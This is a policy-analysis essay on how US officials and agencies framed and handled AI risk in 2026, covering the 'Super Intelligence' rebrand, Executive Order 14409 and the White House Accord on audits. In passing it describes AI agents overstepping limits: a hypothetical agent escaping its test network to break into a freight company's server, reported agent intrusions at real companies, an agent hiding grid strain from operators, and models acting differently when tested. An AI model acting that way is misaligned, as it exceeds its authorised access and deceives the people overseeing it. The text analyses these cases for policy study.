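Senators were willing to mention catastrophe at the same hearing. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atom bomb. When Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, Blumenthal said that some would call them a bomb in a china shop. Bombs are a familiar danger, and officials seem to be embarrassed more by unfamiliar dangers than by large ones.

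### The giggle factor

Astronomers who wanted governments to look for dangerous asteroids had the same trouble a generation earlier, and called it the "giggle factor". The science was respectable by 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs, but protecting the Earth from asteroids still sounded like the plot of a film.

In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. The resulting report, the 1992 *Spaceguard Survey*, came from a workshop led by the planetary scientist David Morrison. It proposed a census of asteroids, a less dramatic project than defending the planet. Six telescopes would spend 25 years finding nearly all the asteroids more than a kilometre wide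 that cross the Earth's orbit. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

In January 1994, Morrison and Clark Chapman described the danger in the journal *Nature* as an insurer would. They estimated that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an impact, similar to the chance of dying in an airliner crash. The chance is surprisingly high because one rare event could kill so many people. If an impact large enough to kill a quarter of humanity comes once in 500,000 years, each person's risk is 1 in 2 million per year, or roughly 1 in 30,000 over a lifetime, before counting smaller impacts.

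By then the advocates had a technical goal, a modest price and a sober comparison. NASA still did not build the six telescopes.

That July, more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over a week. They left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. On 20 July, while fragments were still falling, the House science committee voted to give NASA ten years to catalogue the large asteroids and comets that cross the Earth's orbit. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of the large near-Earth asteroids within a decade. It reached that goal around 2010.

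The comet hardly changed estimates of the risk to the Earth, which were based on craters and counts of asteroids. Morrison and Chapman had published theirs six months earlier. But the comet let people watch a collision happen. On this record, evidence did more than wording to stop the giggling, provided non-specialists could see it. The wording probably helped afterwards, because the committee already had a specific request when it wanted to act. One episode can't show how much the evidence and the wording each contributed.

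The advocates took the name "Spaceguard" from *Rendezvous with Rama*, a 1973 science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke. NASA adopted its survey goal in the same year that Hollywood released *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both about objects on course to hit the Earth. An association with fiction seems to do less harm once people have seen a real example of the danger.

AI is a harder case than asteroids in some ways. A comet striking Jupiter is a larger instance of the process that would destroy a city on Earth. But a chatbot inventing a newspaper article is a different kind of failure from a machine resisting its operators, so a long list of such errors may not make the larger claim sound less odd. The closest equivalent to the comet would be an AI system caught working around its operators' controls, as in the incidents that Senators Cantwell and Rounds described to the White House in October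 2026. AI companies may also have a commercial reason to encourage people to laugh off the danger, which nobody had with asteroids.

### How far the stigma has weakened

By the spring of 2026, a Republican member of Congress could ask seriously about the danger that people had laughed at in 2023. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story that Representative Dave Min's office reposted, describes the meeting. Eli Crane of Arizona, a former Navy SEAL, asked whether any panelist believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

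Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, rejected the extreme claim, telling the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he still said the federal government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, complimented one panellist's automated factories by comparing them to science fiction, calling them "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

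Recent events had partly persuaded the members. Many voiced concern about disclosures from AI companies, such as Anthropic's recent announcement that it was limiting its Mythos model to selected customers because the model could apparently get past ordinary cybersecurity. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might keep American forces from using lethal force because it had judged the act immoral. He was describing a machine overruling its commanders, but he raised it as a military problem and did not mention extinction.

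Crane's question is weaker evidence than it first appears. He asked the panel what it believed without saying what he believed, so the experts carried most of the risk of sounding strange. He is also a combat veteran, which makes him hard to portray as timid. The discussion was low-profile and took place on a day when much of Congress was arguing about surveillance powers and the war with Iran. Members may speak more freely in that setting, as they may in the private briefings that the campaign group ControlAI gives to legislators. Most of the other concerns were more familiar, including federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI's energy use.

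### "Super intelligence" becomes the official term

On 29 September 2026, President Trump made the term most closely tied to the science-fiction version of AI danger official in the US government. His executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had tried out the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

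The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The lawyer Dickey noted in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions stay as they are until Congress acts.

The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That includes spam filters. People who fear superintelligence fear a system that pursues objectives nobody gave it, but the official definition assumes that humans set them.

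The Pentagon followed on 13 November, renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supplies AI tools to the armed forces, the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, as saying that the office would use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Existing programmes and partnerships were to continue uninterrupted. Vincent (2026) explained in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term marked no technical milestone and changed no regulation.

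Vincent also found that the office's redesigned website named only two of its leaders, fewer than earlier versions had. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of Maven, the military's main AI system for command and intelligence. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied", an ordinary concern about oversight that the office's grander name did not address.

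Officials can adopt the term "super intelligence" without accepting the danger. The order presents super intelligence as an achievement that brings promise and limitless opportunity. Trump came closest to acknowledging the danger on 4 December, when, as Giella reported, he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, without saying what that would involve.

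Critics think the new name, "super intelligence", is meant to sell the technology. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a Politico report describing the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing fits that reading. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump signed the order after a meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate accord. The meeting came soon after OpenAI had cancelled the release of its newest model over safety concerns. Some experts called the name more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

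Jason Blazakis took the choice of word more seriously, arguing in *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that Trump had walked into a dispute about where AI is heading. To technology optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen, superintelligence means abundance. To Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it means that people may lose control of something cleverer than themselves. Trump's order took the term from those warning of disaster but used it in the optimists' sense.

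Calling existing government software "super intelligence" could make the loss-of-control argument harder to present to officials. An advocate who warns a federal agency about superintelligence now has to explain that the warning isn't about the software the agency already uses. An official could sincerely reply that the government has had super intelligence for years and nothing terrible has happened.

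Within the executive branch, a federal employee now runs more risk by avoiding the replacement term than by using it, because Trump called people who go on saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". Giella found that most officials were complying, although the State and Energy departments still mixed the two terms on their websites. Outside the federal executive, the replacement term was once embarrassing to use and is now associated with a party. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

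Representative Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reject the new term except for an advanced model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence." He was reserving the word for roughly what Yudkowsky fears. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. An agency that followed the president's order literally would have to interpret such a ban as covering spam filters.

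## Why it matches the work agencies already do

An official who takes AI danger seriously still needs an agency that will act on it. Agencies mostly do what their staff already know how to do, such as testing products, investigating crashes and warning the public about faults. Describing AI as equipment that might fail lets them start with these familiar tasks.

The organisational process model in Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) treats a government as a loose collection of organisations, and its actions as the output of their routines. People tend to explain those actions as if one person had chosen them. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews built the launch sites without camouflage and to the layout they used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. Allison's explanation is that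 the builders had no routine for hiding such sites because they had never had to hide them in the Soviet Union.

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), James Q. Wilson observed that the US workplace safety agency had a duty to protect workers from both injury and disease, but wrote far more rules about injury. Wilson thought this was largely because the causes of injuries are easier to identify. An inspector can see why a worker fell off a platform, but when a chemical plant worker gets cancer fifteen years after starting the job, experts argue about the cause.

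A self-driving car that misreads the road is like the fall from the platform, while a system that has picked up aims its developer didn't intend is more like the cancer, because the cause is hidden and experts dispute it. If Wilson was right, agencies would lean towards the first kind of problem even if all their staff believed in the second.

### What happens when a warning reaches an office

Suppose a researcher writes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, to say that a company's self-driving software fails in low sun. The official who reads the letter needs to know whether the agency has the authority to act and a way to test the claim. The agency can investigate defects and order recalls, and its engineers can reproduce the glare on a test track. Its budget already pays for this work, so the official can open a defect investigation, as the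 agency has done many times before.

Now suppose the researcher writes that a future AI system may resist the people who try to correct it. The official is stuck at the first step, because no statute gives the agency authority over that danger. There is also no agreed test for it, and the agency has no staff or budget assigned to it. The official may believe the researcher and still be unable to do anything except forward the letter. This obstacle would remain even if officials stopped fearing ridicule.

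The staff's training also affects what they do with a warning. Wilson described a long disagreement inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. Although both groups worked under the same law, its lawyers liked simple cases they could soon take to court, while its economists preferred large cases about the structure of whole industries. An office staffed by computer-security specialists will probably treat a report about AI as a report about computer security.

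### Two studies of lobbying in Brussels

If offices recognise only certain kinds of problem, experienced lobbyists probably learn which kinds and adjust what they say. Two studies of the European Commission are relevant, though neither concerns AI. The Commission drafts EU laws, and each proposal belongs to one of its departments, such as environment or trade.

Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015) studied 44 debates over European Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and recorded which aspect of a proposal each of more than 3,000 interest groups emphasised. Groups used public arguments, about matters such as the environment or human rights, much more when the department for environment, justice or health had drafted the proposal. They often used economic arguments when the department for trade, competition, agriculture or the internal market had drafted it.

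That is what the theory predicts, but there is another explanation. A proposal from the environment department is usually about the environment, so groups would talk about the environment whoever was listening. The type of group also mattered, and according to Menne's master's thesis, *Interest groups and information framing at the European Parliament* (2016), it was the most important factor in the Commission study. Menne found much the same in 102 presentations to European Parliament hearings, where the type of committee mattered too. Mahoney had earlier interviewed lobbyists in Brussels and found that only about a third adapted their framing to the context.

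None of this shows that tailoring works, though Boräng and Naurin came closer in 2015 by measuring whether officials and lobbyists saw a proposal the same way. They used 144 face-to-face interviews with Commission officials and lobbyists about 55 proposals. At one level of media coverage, they estimated that a civil society lobbyist had a 46 percent chance of sharing the officials' frame, compared with 13 percent for a business lobbyist. They argued that narrow, self-interested frames do worse when many affected interests take part, and that publicity helps business because business dominates the coverage.

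This is mildly encouraging for nonprofits that warn about AI, since officials do sometimes frame an issue as such groups do. But a shared frame doesn't prove that the lobbyist persuaded the official. The lobbyist may have copied the official, or both may have taken the frame from the proposal's text. The sample was also small, at about 85 usable answers from interest groups.

Lobbyists on the same side also affect each other's results. EUROPP's *Framing and lobbying success* (2018) describes them as "essentially a community of fate". An engineer may explain AI failures to a standards agency in exactly the terms its staff use, and that evening the same staff may hear an ally of the engineer predict human extinction on television.

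### One intrusion, four offices

In a hypothetical incident, a developer is testing an AI agent inside a closed network. The agent needs a file that isn't on the network. It finds a route to the internet, then uses a leaked password to log in to a freight company's server and look for the file. Nobody told it to do this, and the freight company notices two days later.

| Office | What the event becomes | What staff ask first | What they produce | What they may miss |
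|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | An intrusion | How did the intruder get in, and who else is exposed? | An alert, or an order to fix the flaw | Why the agent left its test |
| Standards body | A gap in measurement | What test would show whether an agent stays within its limits? | A test method and voluntary guidance | Whether anyone uses the method |
| Product regulator | A possible defect | Who sold this, and to whom? | A recall, a warning or a fine | Anything that happens before sale |
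| Intelligence service | A possible foreign operation, or a useful new capability | Who was behind it, and could a rival do the same? | A secret assessment | Other companies with the same problem |

Each office would be doing its job properly. The cyber agency would get the freight company to change its passwords, but the agent might find another company next time. The product regulator might have no case, since the developer had not sold the agent to anyone. Only the standards body would likely study the agent's behaviour, and it usually cannot make a developer change it.

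At least two of these offices can work with the engineer's description of this event, that the developer failed to seal a test environment and the agent exceeded its authorised access. They can do much less with the description of an agent pursuing its own ends, even if it is the true one.

### What agencies were asked to do in June 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough test of this account. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical experts considering federal jobs, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The Treasury had played little part in AI policy until then, but it had long been responsible for protecting the financial system, and a program that could find holes in banks' software was a new version of a problem its staff already had.

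On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigned these tasks:

| Office | Task | Deadline | Related work it already did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue directives on civilian agencies' cyber defence; help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | 30 days | Defends civilian federal networks |
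| Department of War; Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of military and national security systems | 30 days | Protect those systems |
| Treasury, consulting CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes | 30 days | Shares information on cyber threats with banks |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days | Oversees federal spending |
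| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days | Manages the federal workforce |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and a voluntary framework for early access to models | 60 days | NSA has deep expertise in hacking and cyber defence |
| Director of the NSA | Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | None given | NSA's AI Security Center helps to evaluate models |
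| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advise on the test and the framework | 60 days | Its centre, CAISI, tests advanced models |
| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None given | Prosecutes computer crime |

In July, the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it worked by "using the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which makes it an excellent example of Allison's point. Someone who had worked in one of these offices ten years earlier would recognise most of the work assigned to it.

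The theory is much worse at predicting which office gets the work. CAISI had agreements with the main AI developers and experience testing their models, but it got only an advisory role, through its parent agency. CISA got several demanding jobs although, as Horizon notes, it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Treasury's large role probably owes as much to Bessent's energy and standing as to the department's routines. Allison's third model, which explains policy as the result of bargaining among officials with unequal power, was meant for cases like this.

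The drafting of the executive order fits that third model. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier outline asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before release. The White House dropped that version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, reportedly intervened to delay it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework.

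The version Trump signed asks for up to 30 days. That period ends when the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may be before the public can use it. The order also states that its framework does not authorize compulsory licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concludes that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without having to approve them.

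The order kept the testing work, but companies negotiated a shorter time for it. A month may be enough to run a test of hacking skill that the NSA has already prepared, but it is less clear that it is enough to find out whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a second arrangement, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. No statute gives it authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management.

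*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists other members including the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and Sacks. The task force will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026).

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

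Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Clayton chairs the force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that AI executives signed in September. Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Those at the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

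So the intelligence director, the Pentagon official and the cyber director have the tasks that come closest to daily contact with AI companies. Yet the force's first case, in which a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, had little to do with spies or enemies. The four leaders then warned companies, in words an aviation or medical-device regulator might have used with a manufacturer, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

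### Whether security language now fits better

Executive Order 14409 is about security throughout and does not contain the words "accident", "reliability" or "safety". The national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later is also about security throughout. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's two aims as speeding up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies and protecting advanced models from foreign theft and manipulation.

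An advocate addressing the federal government in 2026 would therefore have good reason to talk about security, because that is where the government has authority, secure facilities and people who understand the technology. No federal agency has AI accidents as its main job. Britain had reached a similar view in 2025, when it put "security" in the name of its testing institute.

Security agencies still use some of the language of accidents. The June memorandum directed the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which is already meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. A military officer can understand such a failure, for example a weapon firing at the wrong target, even if a talk on misaligned AI would puzzle them.

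But security language usually implies an enemy. The order refers to "external threats", theft by adversaries and criminals. The agent that broke into the freight company fits none of these categories. The break-in would also be hard to prosecute, because the main federal law against computer intrusion generally requires that someone intended the intrusion or knew about it, and nobody did.

The testing framework has the same gap. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished it by their August deadline, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. The tests measure how well a model can hack, but the break-ins raised the question of whether a model will hack when nobody has asked it to. A highly skilled model that always stays within its instructions would pass the order's threshold and get close attention, while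 a mediocre one that keeps entering other people's networks might fall below the threshold and get none.

Security agencies also keep their findings secret, so they are poorly suited to run the shared incident reporting that Arnold and Toner recommended. An AI company that takes part in the classified test may learn its own results, but its competitors and customers will not.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. But it too turns to institutions that already do similar work, recommending the addition of independent assessors from federally funded research centres that already have contracts, secure buildings and staff with the right skills.

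Security language seems to get advocates more access in Washington than accident language does, at least for now. Horizon attributes the current mix of agencies to the effect of advanced models on cybersecurity, and expects other offices to take the lead if the next shock comes in biology. But when officials have to deal with an incident, they use notification and corrective action, which come from the accident tradition. Advocates may therefore be able to use both kinds of language.

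### CAISSI's work and its independence

CAISI, renamed CAISSI in September, is the federal office whose work best matches the engineering-reliability framing. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has also evaluated foreign models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a problem could gain influence in government just by matching an agency's existing work, this centre should have become more important during 2026.

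Instead, the centre lost much of its public role. By 10 June the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this account to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

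The centre's leadership was also unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre's director was hired and fired within days in April. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

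The White House meanwhile took a closer interest in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the plan may not have gone against his wishes.

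Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress results to please the AI industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the centre might then find more faults in AI models than it does now while the public hears about fewer of them.

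The highway safety agency runs cars into walls, publishes what happens to the dummies and sets national standards. Buyers can use a crash-test rating because the manufacturer can't withdraw a bad one. CAISSI's staff may be doing equally good technical work, but without publication or a secure position, a good result from them is much less useful to anyone outside the government.

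## Why it points to remedies officials already know

An agency can't carry out a remedy until someone with authority accepts it, and most proposals are never accepted. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why a few are, using 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

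Kingdon found that specialists often float proposals for years before anyone in power wants them. When a crisis or an election makes a problem urgent, officials have little time to invent a response, so they tend to take one that already exists. The proposals that survived looked technically feasible, including in how an agency would run them from day to day. They also fit the specialists' values and had an acceptable cost, and specialists expected the public and elected politicians to tolerate them.

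Tests, incident reports and audits meet these criteria easily. Governments have required them for aircraft, medicines and company accounts, so lawyers can reuse the wording of existing rules and agencies know what staff they would need. An audit costs the government little if the company pays the auditor. None of these measures stops a company from building what it wants, which matters to officials who value private enterprise.

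A proposal can also outlast the problem it first addressed. In one of Kingdon's examples, advocates presented mass transit as an answer to traffic congestion, then air pollution, then the energy shortage. Officials might likewise adopt AI audits because audits are available, without accepting any particular account of the danger.

### Four ways to explain a harm

A description of a problem also suggests who should fix it. Deborah Stone, another political scientist, argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people demand government action once they see a bad condition as the result of human choices. She sorted explanations by whether a person purposely guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

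| | Someone intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| A person's purpose guided the action | Intentional: assault, oppression, a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent: carelessness, neglect, unforeseen side effects |
| No purpose guided the action | Mechanical: machines, or brainwashed people, that carry out someone else's will | Accidental: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

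If a story presents harm as intentional, the remedy is to punish the culprit. If it presents the harm as inadvertent, somebody should have known better, so the remedy is training, warnings or a duty of care. If it presents the harm as mechanical, investigators look for whoever set the machine going. If it presents the harm as accidental, nobody is to blame, and the government can do little except help the victims.

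Stone thought that much of politics consisted of moving a problem from one of these categories to another. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that car makers had chosen to save money on safety, at a time when most people blamed crashes on bad driving. The next year Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars. People accused of causing harm, by contrast, try to present it as an accident.

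The word "accident" is misleading here because it has two meanings. Amodei and colleagues used it for unintended harm caused by poor design. People are responsible for designs, so this kind of harm belongs in Stone's inadvertent category. That is why the engineering framing can offer remedies, since a developer that tested too little can test more. If the failure were an accident in Stone's sense, like a lightning strike, no audit would have prevented it. A company whose agent has broken into someone's server can therefore call the break-in an accident either to admit poor design or to deny responsibility.

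When AI danger is described as deliberate misuse, the remedy is the police. After signing a safety pledge with AI executives on 29 September 2026, President Trump said that when the models were not used for good, "we are going to nab them". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to do this. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually handles careless companies. A mechanical description would suit an autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its commander selected.

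Stone's table has no good place for a system with aims of its own. Suppose the second account of the blackout was true, and the agent running the power stations hid the signs of strain and delayed the operators to keep earning revenue. The agent's conduct looks intentional, but nobody can jail or shame software. The developer's conduct looks inadvertent, because it built the agent deliberately but never wanted a blackout. Telling the developer to take more care only helps if somebody knows how to train such an agent safely. The mechanical category doesn't fit either, since the agent was not carrying out anyone's will.

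So the explanation needs two actors in two different categories. Stone argued that complicated explanations do badly in politics because they don't identify one place where somebody could take control. An official who has to make a recommendation will probably focus on the developer, because laws can regulate it. The engineering framing describes the developer's part of the explanation.

Lawyers are already arguing about who is responsible in such cases. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs say that it is not a sufficient defence that the agents acted autonomously. If the court agrees, a developer could be liable for an intrusion that none of its employees ordered.

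### When people dislike the cure

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion and tested it in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In their main climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some participants also read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about a free-market remedy, such as profitable green technology.

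Republicans were given the same scientific claim about rising temperatures, but only 22 percent of those who read about regulation as the remedy agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as stated, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers, but liberals showed a similar tendency in an experiment about crime. Supporters of gun control played down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

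If officials react the same way, a warning about AI should meet less disbelief when it comes with a request for testing than with a request to stop. Trump's behaviour on 29 September is at least consistent with this. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised not to support "guardrails" and said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Later that day, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI, he announced a pledge of internal and external reviews.

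But Trump may have held the same view of the danger all day and preferred a less burdensome response. Campbell and Kay measured what people believed, and nobody has done that for the president. Their experiments were also small, with 120 to 188 people each, and tested members of the public rather than officials, who have staff to brief them and constituents to answer to. Republicans may also dislike restraint on AI less than they dislike a carbon tax, since most of them already think AI is developing too fast.

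### Cover for the official who signs

Even officials who fully believe a warning have a personal reason to choose a familiar remedy. In *The Blame Game* (2011), public administration scholar Christopher Hood wrote that people blame an official when they see a harm as avoidable and the official as responsible for it. Officials protect themselves by making excuses, handing responsibility to somebody else, and choosing policies that are hard to blame them for, which includes following standard procedures and doing what everyone else does.

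An outside audit is a standard procedure, and it leaves part of the judgement to the auditor. Suppose a city official buys an AI program that assigns ambulances, and it sends them all to the wrong hospitals. If the official had insisted on an audit, investigators would start with the auditor and the developer. If the official had instead relied on a new safeguard that one researcher recommended, investigators would ask why, and they might do so even if the safeguard had been more likely to work.

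Officials' preference for audits is therefore poor evidence that audits work. The protection audits offer can also fail. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and by 2002 the audits protected neither Andersen nor the regulators who had relied on them. Congress responded by making audit requirements stricter.

### The White House Accord

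On 29 September, Trump and the executives signed a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, describes it as one page long, with no penalties or timeline. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok model.

The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each has a close counterpart in the financial reporting rules for American listed companies. Many of those rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

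| The accord | Financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Managers maintain controls over the company's accounts and assess them every year |
| An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | An internal audit department, which the New York Stock Exchange requires, checks the controls |
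| An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | An outside accounting firm audits the accounts and, at larger companies, the controls |
| An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them | An audit committee of independent directors hires and oversees the outside auditor |

This layer-by-layer match is an inference from the two sets of rules. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assurance, comes closest to drawing it in *Schellman CEO*, which compares the accord's audits with standards the assurance profession developed for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. Desai does not say that the drafters copied financial rules, and they may just have written down how large companies usually manage risk.

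Accountants had suggested something similar before the accord existed. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) discussed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, and warned that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. By early November, the accounting firm EY had published guidance on the accord, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), under the heading of audit. A remedy that an existing profession can supply looks feasible in Kingdon's sense, and the profession has a commercial reason to recommend it.

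Financial auditing suits AI in one respect, because it allows for deception. Unlike a turbine, a manager can deceive an inspector, so auditors ask the bank how much money a company has instead of relying on the company's word. If AI models can tell when someone is testing them, their evaluators need to be similarly suspicious. But nobody outside the model has an independent record of its aims, as a bank does of a company's cash.

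The accord also lacks many of the rules that make financial audits effective. The 2002 law created a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made executives certify the accounts, with possible prison terms for knowingly false statements. The year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing it and $27 million for other work. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help design a company's controls and then judge them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

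Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that he expected the companies to be "policing each other". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The companies have since agreed to dates, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. These commitments to the Super Intelligence Force remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

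A financial auditor checks accounts against published accounting standards, but these auditors may be at work a month before the companies have minimum standards to check against. The companies will also write those standards themselves. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so even a well-qualified auditor will have difficulty.

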